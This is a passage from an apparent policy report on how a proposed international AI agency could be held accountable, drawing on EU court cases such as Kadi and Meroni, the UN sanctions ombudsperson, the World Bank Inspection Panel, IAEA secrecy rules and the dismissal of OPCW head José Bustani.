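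Member states and the main EU institutions can challenge a decision without showing that it affects them. A company can sue if the decision is addressed to it. Otherwise, it usually has to show "direct and individual concern", a test that the court interpreted strictly in 1963. Plaumann, a German importer, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on clementines. The court refused to hear the challenge because anyone could import clementines, so nothing set Plaumann apart from other traders. A later reform relaxed the test for some general rules that take effect without further measures.

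There are four grounds for annulment, and they correspond closely to the kinds of abuse an AI agency might commit:

| Ground | Possible case against an AI agency |
|---|---|
| Lack of competence | It requires a licence for computing that the treaty does not cover |
| Breach of an essential procedural requirement | It revokes a licence without hearing the company |
| Breach of the treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application | It punishes one company and spares another that did the same thing |
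| Misuse of powers | It pauses a training run to help a competitor |

Misuse of powers is the hardest ground to prove, since officials seldom write down an improper motive. A company may have a better chance of succeeding by showing that the stated reasons don't fit the evidence.

Judges give EU officials some latitude on complex technical questions. They look for a manifest error instead of deciding the question afresh. But they also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it can support the conclusion.

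A 1991 case shows how judges can review technical decisions without being scientists. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from import duty. The Commission refused, on the advice of a group of experts who thought a European instrument would do. The court found that the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge and had not consulted anyone who had it. It ruled the decision invalid without having to compare the microscopes.

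Judges sometimes examine the scientific evidence more closely. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The classification relied on a rat study. To judge whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs, a scientific committee had used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and the clumps take up more space. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. Judges could examine an AI agency's tests similarly, for example by asking whether the testers had counted a model's failed attempts as well as its successes.

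If the company wins, the court declares the decision void and the institution must undo its effects. But the decision normally stays in force until the court rules, and General Court cases have recently averaged about a year and a half. The court's president can suspend the decision before then if the company has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh the opposing ones. Judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

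### The Meroni limits

EU judges have also limited how much discretion an institution can delegate. In the 1950s, the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that taxed steel companies to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill.

The court annulled the bill in 1958. It held that the High Authority could not delegate powers it did not have, or free the two bodies from duties it had to follow itself, such as giving reasons. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court could review against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would shift responsibility to people who did not have it under the treaty.

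The court applied these limits more generously in 2014. The EU had allowed its financial markets agency, in an emergency, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall). The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court disagreed because the law restricted the power. The agency could act only if a threat to the financial system crossed borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it. It also had to consult others and review its ban at least every three months.

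The AI drafts' power to pause training runs would have trouble meeting the Meroni rule. "Worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" gives a judge almost nothing to measure a decision against, and the drafts don't require a pause to be reviewed. The rule doesn't bind international organisations outside the EU, and a treaty can grant whatever discretion its parties like. But it is a useful drafting rule for an agency that will have a court, since judges can hardly enforce unwritten limits.

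### The Kadi cases

EU courts have also ruled on a security measure that came from the UN. On October 17, 2001, after a request by the United States, a Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the EU froze Kadi's two days later, before anyone had given him a hearing or shown him any evidence.

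Kadi asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation that froze his assets. The General Court refused in 2005. It held that the EU had to obey the Security Council, so judges could check the regulation only against the few rules of international law that bind even the UN.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2008. It held that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, wherever it originated, but did not claim any power over the Security Council. The authorities could freeze assets without warning, because a warning might defeat the purpose, but then had to give their reasons and a hearing as quickly as possible. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure.

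The UN committee released a short summary of its reasons that October. The Commission gave Kadi 19 days to comment, then renewed the freeze in November with no evidence beyond the summary. Kadi sued again and won in the General Court in 2010. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with the support of 13 other governments, and lost.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) examines each of the committee's five allegations. The committee had said that Kadi owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, but it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates, so he could not answer. It had also said that people might have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he was a major shareholder. This allegation was specific enough, but nobody produced any evidence. In 1992 he had hired a man with alleged links to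 bin Laden. The court accepted that this might have justified the original freeze, but not its renewal 16 years after the hiring. The court found no well-supported allegation, though a single one would have been enough to keep the freeze.

The judgment also sets out how to handle secret evidence. The authority has the burden of proving its allegations. Judges can demand confidential material, and the authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold it from them. If it still refuses, they decide without the material. When there are good security reasons to keep evidence from the accused, judges can have a summary disclosed to him, and they can give the evidence less weight because he could not respond to it. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) suggests that the Court of Justice, by checking the facts so fully, may have gone further than the lower court towards reviewing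 the UN's own decision.

UN practice changed while the litigation continued. From 2006 the Security Council required more detail from states that proposed names, in 2008 it ordered the committee to publish summaries of its reasons, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Kadi's case was only one source of pressure for these reforms, along with other lawsuits and several governments. But it gave the Council a strong reason to act because it threatened to make UN sanctions unenforceable across the EU. The committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after a review by the ombudsperson (United Nations, *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi*, 2012).

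By then he had spent 11 years on the list. The EU judgments were also not binding outside the EU, and an American judge upheld a separate US freeze in 2012.

The method used in Kadi might work against an AI agency that has no court. Governments would have to carry out the agency's orders, so the South Korean company with the paused training run could ask a South Korean court to review the government's part in the pause. Only companies in countries with independent courts would have this protection, so companies in China mostly would not. If South Korean judges allowed the run to resume, other states might accuse South Korea of breaking the treaty.

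A fair court at the agency would give national judges a reason not to review the agency's decisions themselves. Since 1986, for example, Germany's Constitutional Court has declined to review EU law against German basic rights as long as the EU's own courts protect those rights adequately.

### A court for an AI agency

Most of the cases above took far longer than a training run, but international courts can act quickly when their rules require it. The law of the sea tribunal has a special procedure for detained ships. In its first case, in 1997, it ordered Guinea to release an oil tanker, the *Saiga*, in return for a financial guarantee. In 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States not to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it considered Germany's complaint about his trial, but Arizona executed him the same day.

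| Case | Time from filing to ruling |
|---|---|
| Maritime Safety Committee opinion | Over 14 months |
| WHO nuclear weapons opinion | Nearly 3 years |
| Kadi's first annulment | 6 years and 8 months |
| Release of the *Saiga* | 3 weeks |
| Order in the LaGrand case | 1 day |

Speed therefore depends on procedure, at least for interim rulings, but a quick ruling does not ensure compliance. Guinea kept the *Saiga* for almost three more months, and the American authorities ignored the LaGrand order. A court can secure compliance more easily from an agency than from states, because the agency's staff work under the same treaty that created the court.

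The treaty could let the order to pause the training run take effect at once but require the agency to send its evidence to a duty judge within three days. The judge would decide within another week whether the pause should continue, and a full panel would rule within 60 days. If the agency missed its deadline, the pause would lapse. These periods are guesses, but they would require the agency to defend a pause that could otherwise continue indefinitely.

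The judge should probably leave the pause in place when the case is doubtful. If each of the company's 160 chips rents for $2.50 an hour, 60 days of idle time costs about $576,000, which the agency could repay if the pause was a mistake. The company might lose more than that to faster competitors, but no payment could make up for letting a dangerous model finish training.

The court would need to see the agency's secret evidence, including model tests and intelligence from governments. The rules from Kadi's case would work reasonably well, with security-cleared lawyers arguing for the company in closed hearings. Under these rules, though, an intelligence service might let a justified order fail rather than reveal how it had learned of a secret data centre. The court could then let the order stand for a few weeks while inspectors looked for evidence that the agency could use openly.

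Technical competence seems easier to provide. In Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, technically qualified judges sit alongside legal ones. AI specialists could serve as judges in the same way, though many of them will have worked for the companies or governments in dispute. A larger pool of part-time judges would make it easier to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. No single state should be able to block appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

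The rules on standing should be broader than the EU's. Under the EU's rules, a company in Plaumann's position might be unable to challenge an order pausing a whole class of training runs, because the order would affect many others equally. The treaty could let any person or firm challenge an order that stops their work, takes their equipment or restricts their research. It should also let member states challenge decisions that are too lenient. A company that receives an improper exemption will not complain about it, so a court open only to those whom the agency restricts would almost never hear cases about favouritism.

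The objection that judges would second-guess security decisions is more serious than the complaint about delay. Judges have no special ability to predict what a new model will do, and under the assumptions behind both AI drafts, one wrong annulment could be catastrophic. Unfreezing one man's money carried far less risk, so Kadi's success doesn't show that judges should review a pause as boldly.

Much of what a court would check requires little prediction of danger. Judges can decide whether the treaty covers a training run, whether the agency heard the company, and whether it treated similar cases alike. When reviewing the agency's assessment of danger, they could follow the EU's approach and ask only whether competent people had reached a defensible conclusion from accurate evidence. They could also follow the 2008 Kadi judgment by declaring an order unlawful but leaving it in force briefly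 while the agency corrected it. That would protect the public from most judicial mistakes and still prevent the agency from ignoring the company.

The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a court that could overrule the council in the Coalition draft, since each wants to make the final decisions about its own security. They might accept a court that reviewed only decisions by the technical body and the director-general. Such a court could not stop the two governments from acting together against a third country, but it could hear the South Korean company's complaint about the pause, because the pause is the technical body's decision. The two powers would lose little by accepting this court, and other states would have a better reason to join.

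## Ombudspersons, inspection panels and appeal boards

Governments that won't subject an organisation to a court's jurisdiction sometimes accept a less powerful reviewer. An ombudsperson usually recommends a remedy instead of ordering one. An inspection panel examines whether an organisation has followed its own rules. An appeal board is part of the agency whose decisions it reviews, but its members work independently of management and can often overturn those decisions. How much protection people get depends on who appoints the reviewer, who may complain, what evidence the reviewer sees, and whether the findings are binding.

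### The UN sanctions ombudsperson

The ombudsperson's office, created in 2009 during the period of Yassin Kadi's lawsuits, reviews requests from people and organisations to be removed from the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). The secretary-general appoints the ombudsperson after consulting the committee that runs the list. All 15 members of the Security Council sit on that committee. The first four ombudspersons had all been judges. The fourth, Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, took the post in 2022, according to European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022).

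The current procedure, set out in a resolution text from the United Nations (2024), starts with a petition from the listed person. A government can't file one for somebody else. The ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and the committee's monitoring experts. Two months of dialogue follow, in which the ombudsperson questions the petitioner, in person if possible. Either stage can be extended by two months. The ombudsperson then sends the committee a report recommending that it keep or remove the name.

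If the ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list unless a committee member proposes removal and all the others agree. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes its discussion, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they don't all agree, any member can send the question to the Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide while the sanctions continue.

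Apart from the referral, this is the reverse consensus rule that the WTO uses for panel rulings. Until 2011 removal needed ordinary consensus, so one objection kept a name on the list. Suppose that each of the 15 members independently opposes a removal with probability 0.9. Under the old rule the petitioner would have had practically no chance. Under the present rule, if nobody refers the case, the removal goes through 79% of the time (1 − 0.9^15), because all 15 members must object to keep the name on the list.

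A referral could undo this protection, since a permanent member could veto a resolution to remove the name. The text doesn't make clear what happens if the Council doesn't reach a decision. In the rule's first decade, however, no member referred a case and the committee never overrode a recommendation to remove someone. Perhaps governments didn't want to defend a weak listing before the full Council.

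Yassine Chekkouri's petition to be removed from the list took 14 months, according to *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). The petition went to the committee on June 23, 2023. Collecting information took six months, and Malanjum submitted his report four months later, in April 2024. He presented it to the committee in June. Chekkouri was removed from the list on August 23 and received a redacted copy of the report two weeks later. Another petitioner, Lionel Dumont, was removed exactly 60 days after the report on his case was presented. In three refusals from the same period, the committee decided on the day of the presentation, so a successful petitioner can wait two months longer for the result than an unsuccessful one.

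*Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (Malanjum, 2025) reports that the office had accepted 112 petitions by March 28, 2025. The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations had left the list. Petitions have become less likely to succeed. An earlier report (United Nations, 2019) counted 57 removals in 74 cases, or 77%, but only 15 of the 31 cases decided between the two reports succeeded. The clearest mistakes may have come off the list first, or later ombudspersons may have been stricter, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

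New petitions have also become rare. The office accepted one in the year to March 2025. Malanjum thought many listed people, especially in South-East Asia, didn't know the procedure existed.

### Secret evidence and short contracts

The ombudsperson has no right to see intelligence files. By 2025 the office had arrangements for classified information with 22 states, plus one ad hoc arrangement. It may not disclose confidential material without the written consent of the state that supplied it. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer the ombudsperson's requests. This doesn't necessarily hurt the petitioner, because Malanjum held that once a petitioner has given reasons for removal, the states that want to keep the listing have to answer them.

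The ombudsperson reviews only whether the listing is justified now, not whether the committee was right to list the person in the first place. Someone who spent ten years on the list by mistake therefore gets no finding that the original listing was wrong, and no compensation.

The office's worst defect is its working conditions. The ombudsperson is a consultant whose contract depends on approval of the UN budget, and Malanjum wrote in 2025 that the UN could no longer guarantee the funding for longer periods. In one case the UN had no money for his travel, so he cancelled interviews with the petitioner and a character witness and had to ask the committee for two extra months. Translation delays held up other reports. The ombudsperson has no deputy, and the post was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. Malanjum resigned with effect from October 2025. A United Nations (2026) list of documents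 includes the office's report for the seven months to July 2026, so the office has continued since he left.

Short contracts are a wider problem in the UN. Ombuds Blog's *New Report Outlines Reforms for UN Ombuds Network* (2025) describes a review by UN inspectors that raised the same concern about ombuds offices in UN agencies.

People on the UN's other sanctions lists have had much less protection. In late 2024 those lists named 414 people and 104 organisations, according to the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). From 2006 they could write to a "focal point", an official in the UN Secretariat who passed their requests to the right committee. In July 2024 the Security Council replaced this official with a focal point from outside the Secretariat, who gathers information, interviews petitioners and reports to the committees. But a name still comes off a list only if the committee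 agrees. The UN asked for three staff to support the new focal point, and its budget advisers recommended two.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's board set up its Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found that the Bank had neglected its own resettlement rules when it financed the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The Panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they can't hope to win reappointment or a better job there by pleasing the Bank.

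Two or more people in a project's area who share a concern can ask the World Bank's Inspection Panel for an investigation. They must claim that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or probably will, and they must have raised the problem with Bank staff first. Management has 21 working days to respond, and the Panel then has another 21 to decide whether to recommend an investigation. If the board approves, the Panel can question Bank staff and read Bank records. It then reports to the board, and management proposes remedies. The Panel can't stop a project or award compensation.

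In its first three decades, the World Bank's Inspection Panel received roughly 170 requests and investigated about a quarter of them. Some investigations had large effects. In 1995, the Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal after the Panel's first case. In 2015, residents in Uganda complained that workers on a Bank-financed road had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding that December and later tightened its rules on abuse by contractors' workers.

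A critical finding can also lead a state to take its project outside the reviewer's authority. In 2000 the Panel criticised a plan to move about 58,000 farmers onto land in Qinghai that Tibetans and Mongols used. China withdrew its loan request and said it would fund the project itself. Any state that can do without an AI agency could respond the same way.

The board and management limited the Panel from the start. During the 1990s the board rejected several investigations the Panel had recommended, partly because borrowing governments saw them as attacks on their sovereignty. Management also presented plans of action before the board voted, which let directors treat the problem as solved. In 1999 the board promised to approve recommended investigations without debating their merits, and it stopped management from presenting such plans before the vote. A reform in 2020 added a mediation service.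 If the complainants and the borrower choose mediation, the Panel's investigation waits for up to a year, or longer if both agree. Mediation may get complainants a settlement sooner, but it postpones any finding about the Bank's own conduct.

The International Finance Corporation has its own independent reviewer. In the Gujarat power plant case, that reviewer found in 2013 that the corporation had not properly examined the plant's effects on local people. Management disputed much of the finding. The residents had no way to make the corporation act on it, and they later lost in the American courts.

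### Boards of appeal and the ombudsman in the EU

Several EU agencies have boards of appeal whose decisions can bind them. The chemicals agency's board of appeal, for example, includes lawyers and scientists. The agency's management board appoints the members from candidates proposed by the European Commission, and they may not hold any other post in the agency. An appeal normally suspends the agency's decision, and the board of appeal can replace that decision with its own.

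The EU's three financial supervisory authorities share an appeal board with different rules. An appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless the board orders it. The board has three months to rule, and the authority has to follow the ruling. A company that loses before either board can take its case to the General Court.

EU courts have ruled that an agency's appeal board must examine technical questions fully, even though judges would not. The case concerned Aquind, a company planning an undersea power cable between England and France. The EU energy regulators' agency refused to exempt the company from EU electricity rules, and the agency's appeal board upheld the refusal in 2018 after checking only for manifest errors. The General Court annulled the board's decision in 2020, reasoning that judges show restraint on technical questions because they lack the specialist knowledge available to the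 board. The Court of Justice agreed in 2023. This difference in expertise is the best argument for giving an AI agency an appeal board even if it also has a court.

The European Ombudsman has a much broader remit but can't issue binding orders. The European Parliament elects the ombudsman, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss her, at the Parliament's request. Any EU citizen, resident or registered company can complain about poor administration by an EU body. That body must give the ombudsman access to its files, subject to security rules for classified documents. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and 492 new inquiries. The ombudsman closed inquiries within 150 days on average.

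Between 2014 and 2019, EU bodies accepted between 77% and 90% of the ombudsman's proposals each year. These rates combine small suggestions with formal findings of maladministration, so they are weak evidence of whether EU bodies comply when doing so would harm their interests. In 2022 the ombudsman criticised the Commission's handling of a request for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, but the Commission still didn't produce them. In May 2025 the General Court annulled a refusal to release the messages, but only after *The New York Times* sued.

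| Reviewer | Independence | Who can complain | Evidence | Speed | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions ombudsperson | Weak: a consultant on an insecure contract | Listed people and organisations | What states choose to share | About 14 months in recent cases | Removal takes effect unless all 15 members reject it or one refers it |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Strong: one term, no later job at the Bank | Two or more affected people | Bank staff and records | Often over a year | None; the board decides |
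| EU boards of appeal | Moderate: the agency's management board appoints | Mostly companies that a decision affects | The agency's file and the parties' evidence | Three months at the financial authorities, often over a year at the chemicals agency | Binding, with recourse to the courts |
| European Ombudsman | Strong: Parliament elects, only a court dismisses | Any EU citizen, resident or registered company | EU files, with limits on secret ones | 150 days on average | None; EU bodies accept most proposals |

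The UN ombudsperson has the least secure position in the table but has probably changed more outcomes than a purely advisory office would have. This is mostly because a recommendation takes effect if the committee does nothing, so the petitioner needs only one member who won't join the others in rejecting it.

### A reviewer for an AI agency

An AI agency could have an ombudsperson for complaints about how it treats people and states, and a technical appeal board for disputes about licences and thresholds.

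Suppose a machine-learning researcher in Brazil discovers that the agency has been monitoring where she works because of an old paper on a restricted topic. Both AI drafts allow such monitoring, and neither lets her contest it. The UN's default rule would suit her case well. The ombudsperson would read her file, hear from her and report within three months. If the report recommended ending the monitoring, it would stop 30 days later unless every council member voted to continue it. Ending it by mistake would do limited harm, because the agency would still watch the large chip clusters she would need to build anything dangerous.

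The rule protects the ombudsperson only if the council is fairly large. On the assumption used above, a 15-member council like the one in the ISIA draft would fail to agree on overriding her 79% of the time, but a two-member council, as in the Coalition draft, would fail only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9^2). Under the Coalition draft, an override should therefore also need the consent of, say, two-thirds of the other member states. Neither version should copy the UN's referral clause, which lets a single determined government get around the rule.

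A researcher would also have to know about the monitoring to complain. The UN relies on governments to inform the people on its list, and Malanjum's experience suggests that many never hear about the ombudsperson. The agency should notify researchers itself and should need its ombudsperson's permission to delay the notice.

For laboratories, the EU's appeal boards are the better model. The hospital whose X-ray model needs a licence because the agency counts the computation used to train the original model could appeal to a board of two AI specialists and a lawyer. The board would decide whether that reading of the treaty makes sense, and the agency would have to follow its ruling. A wait of up to three months, the limit at the EU's financial authorities, would be tolerable if the board could let the hospital continue in the meantime. As at those authorities, an appeal should not automatically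 suspend an order, or a company could appeal just to finish a dangerous training run.

The record gives less support for using an appeal board to challenge an urgent pause. None of the reviewers in the table routinely decides within days, and a five-week run would be over before the fastest of them had to rule. Courts have occasionally decided within days, so a duty judge seems better suited to make the first decision. The appeal board could then examine the model tests in full.

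A small state's complaint would probably concern selective enforcement. For example, the state might have received 20 challenge inspections in a year while a neighbour with similar data centres received none. Judging whether the difference is justified requires access to both countries' files. An ombudsperson could read them and publish a conclusion without revealing either country's secrets, but could not order the council to stop. The European figures suggest that an institution accepts most such criticism, but the World Bank's history suggests that a powerful state can ignore it. None of the four reviewers regularly hears complaints from governments, so this part of the design is the most speculative.

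The evidence is firmer on appointments and money. The World Bank's single terms and ban on later employment are worth copying, and the UN's experience shows that the ombudsperson also needs a secure contract and a deputy. The three-yearly review conference in both AI drafts could elect the ombudsperson for one six-year term, and the agency could set aside the salary and travel budget for the full term in advance. The ombudsperson should also be free to open an investigation without the council's permission, since the World Bank's board used its power to authorize investigations to protect the bank's management.

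The ombudsperson and the appeal board should have a right to see everything the agency holds, which is a stronger rule than any of the bodies discussed above has for intelligence. Some of the material will come from national intelligence services that would rather withhold it, and voluntary sharing probably won't be enough, judging by the 22 arrangements made in 15 years. The treaty could extend the rule from Kadi's case to both reviewers, so that they disregard any evidence the agency won't show them.

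## Transparency, audit and removal of the agency's leaders

A reviewer who can read the agency's files mainly helps people who already have a complaint. Everyone else, including most governments without a council seat, can judge the agency only by what it discloses. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can remove a director-general who has abused her position. But governments can also use the power of removal to intimidate an honest director-general.

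### What the IAEA keeps secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must keep confidential much of what it learns about the states it inspects. Iran, which has complained about leaks since 2005, quoted the main rules in a letter the IAEA published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The agency can publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material only if its board decides to and the states concerned consent. Staff may not use what they learn for private advantage, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

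These rules protect inspected states, but the IAEA has also kept much of its own conduct secret. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, reported in 2015 that the board had decided in 1996 to release most of its documents after two years, but had never published that decision and had released very few documents since. At the agency's headquarters in Vienna, researchers could not read the minutes of a 1969 board meeting that were available in the US National Archives.

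The most important restricted document is probably the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which describes how inspections went. A former IAEA lawyer quoted by McIntosh and Burr said the secretariat had often proposed releasing it, so the secrecy seems to come from the member states at least as much as from the staff. FDD (2017), an American think tank, objected that the report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their minimum goals for each facility and state. If so, even the governments that receive it can't easily tell how well the agency is working.

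The agency has good reason to be cautious about what it publishes. One critic recalled seeing an unpublished report on how often the agency's cameras in one country had stopped working. Taxpayers have a fair interest in that figure, but it could also help a government move nuclear material while a camera is off. The agency could publish a worldwide average at once and the national figures a few years later.

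Restricting a report doesn't reliably keep it secret either. Journalists obtained a February 2015 report on Iran weeks before the board released it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, is labelled "For official use only", but anyone can read it online. A leak is often worse than publication, because the leaker chooses when the report comes out and perhaps which passages people see. A planned release, with the inspected state's secrets removed, gives everyone the same text on the same day.

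The agency's finances get more open scrutiny than its inspections. An external auditor, usually the head of a member state's national audit office, checks the accounts first. The board then examines them and makes recommendations on them to the conference of all members, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). An internal oversight office investigates fraud and misconduct, but it reports to the director-general, so it is badly placed to investigate him.

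### Disclosure and audit in the AI drafts

Under both AI drafts, member states may get only a summary of model tests unless the director-general thinks that fuller release may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. This condition makes alarming results more likely to be released in full than reassuring ones. If further tests showed that the paused South Korean model was harmless, publishing the results would not reduce the risk of extinction, so the exception would not cover the evidence the company most needed.

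Scher and colleagues point out that confidentiality has not stopped the IAEA from publishing regular, detailed reports, though McIntosh and Burr describe its many reports on Iran as an exception. Neither AI draft requires such reports, nor does either oblige the agency to publish its council's votes, the number of inspections in each country or its accounts. The conference oversees the budget under the ISIA draft, but under the Coalition draft the two-member council adopts it, and other states have no stated right to see how the agency spends the money.

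Neither draft provides for an outside auditor or an independent investigator. Both drafts require states to log the access they give agency staff to training data. If states had to share those logs, an auditor could, besides checking the accounts, pick log entries at random and ask the staff to justify them. The auditor would not need to see the data itself. If 2% of the entries were improper, a sample of 50 would have a 64% chance of including at least one improper entry (1 − 0.98^50), and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. Sampling would not catch someone who copied files without leaving a log entry, so physical controls, such as the Coalition draft's ban on removing storage devices, would still matter.

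A treaty could set different rules for the secrets of inspected companies and for the agency's own conduct:

| Information | Who sees it first | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Council votes | All member states, the same day | Each member's vote, after six months |
| Orders to pause training | The developer and all member states, with reasons | The order and its reasons, without technical details |
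| Challenge inspections | The council and the inspected state | The country and the general result, after the visit |
| Model tests | The developer and any reviewer | A summary, including reassuring results |
| Accounts and audits | All member states | The full accounts and the auditor's opinion |
| Inquiries into senior officials | The accused official and the council | The findings and the official's reply |

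The six-month delay in publishing votes is a compromise between informing citizens and protecting small states from the kind of trade retaliation that followed the 2005 vote on Iran. It would not prevent retaliation, and other governments would know the result at once, but it would spare governments some public pressure while a dispute was at its height.

### Whistleblowers inside the agency

The whistleblower clauses in the two drafts are nearly identical. They protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the agency or a member state credible information about a violation of the treaty or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. Their examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues list only violations by states and developers.

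Suppose an inspector discovers that a colleague has copied a company's model weights for his home government. She could probably claim protection for reporting it, because the clauses cover employees and public officials, and the copying arguably breaks the treaty's confidentiality rules. But the duty to prevent retaliation falls on states, and the council's penalties for breaking it apply to states. If the director-general dismissed her, neither draft would give her a remedy, and the agency's immunity would probably prevent her from suing in national courts.

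The clauses apply less clearly to other misconduct. A director-general could follow the exemption procedure correctly while assuring the council, against her staff's advice, that a friendly company's project is safe. An employee who reported her would have to show a serious risk of extinction to be sure of protection. The clauses almost certainly don't cover expense fraud or harassment.

The reporting channel is also a problem because the agency runs it under the director-general's authority. Staff can bypass her by reporting to a member state instead. Under the Coalition draft, however, the technical body must share everything with the two powers, with no exception for whistleblowers' reports, so if a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre, the agency might send the report to Beijing. Another clause allows the agency to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary,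 but the draft doesn't specify which rule prevails, and a detailed report can identify its source even without a name.

Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA's inspection system has no explicit protection for informants, so their clause is an improvement. To cover the agency, the clause would need to mention misconduct by agency staff, forbid the agency to retaliate and let staff report to someone outside the director-general's control. It should also give staff access to a tribunal. Many international organisations already let their staff sue before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Senior staff need this protection too. Fauth (2006), in *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions*, describes the case of a director at the UN's telecommunication agency who was harassed as a whistleblower.

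### The removal of José Bustani

The same tribunal decided the best-known case about the removal of an agency's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for another four years.

In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, and in March it proposed a motion of no confidence in the Executive Council. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members voted for the motion, five voted against it and 18 abstained. It failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of the conference of all member states, which dismissed him on April 22 by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

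The two bodies counted abstentions differently. The conference needed two-thirds of the states voting yes or no, and 48 of those 55 (87%) voted yes. But those 48 were slightly less than half of the states taking part, so the dismissal would have failed under the council's rule.

The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale, and he responded to the charges. In its decision, the conference mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in him. Bustani has said that Washington's real motive was to stop him from bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because his inspectors might then have weakened the case for war. The tribunal did not rule on that claim.

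The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority over the case because the dismissal was a political decision and Bustani wasn't an ordinary employee. The judges disagreed, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons. They added that fixed terms help keep heads of organisations independent, and that this protection would disappear if states could end those terms whenever they liked.

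The judges accepted that serious misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, so they ruled his dismissal unlawful. They awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 for the injury and €5,000 in costs.

He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had led the OPCW for about a year when the tribunal ruled in July 2003. The government that led the campaign faced no separate penalty, because the organisation paid the damages. A future director-general could reasonably conclude that she would lose her post if she defied a large contributor, even if a court later agreed with her.

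A *Casenote* on the judgment observes that an agency's head is not only an employee. She also deals with governments on the organisation's behalf, and if most of them distrust her, inspections may suffer even when she has done nothing wrong. But a director-general who investigates powerful states fairly may lose their confidence as a result, so distrust alone seems too dangerous a ground for dismissal.

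Fixed contracts also protect officials from the director-general. *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization (WTO) to compensate two deputy directors-general. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, had ended their contracts soon after taking office in March 2021, so they too waited years for a ruling.

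### The European Commission in 1999 and since

The procedure that led to the European Commission's resignation in 1999 was better. In late 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, gave members of the European Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. The Commission suspended him on half pay. In January 1999 the Parliament rejected a motion of censure that would have removed all the commissioners, but it agreed with the Commission to let five independent experts investigate.

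The experts reported on March 15. They found that Édith Cresson, the research commissioner, had shown favouritism in hiring an acquaintance, but they found no evidence that any commissioner had personally profited from fraud. They also found that the commissioners had lost control of the administration they led, and wrote that it was becoming hard to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The whole Commission resigned that night.

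The inquiry let members of the Parliament judge evidence instead of rumours, and the Commission could not easily dismiss the findings of experts it had helped to choose. A few weeks later, the EU set up a more independent anti-fraud office. The outcome was still crude because commissioners whom the experts had not criticised lost their posts along with Cresson. A later treaty change let the Commission's president require a single commissioner to resign.

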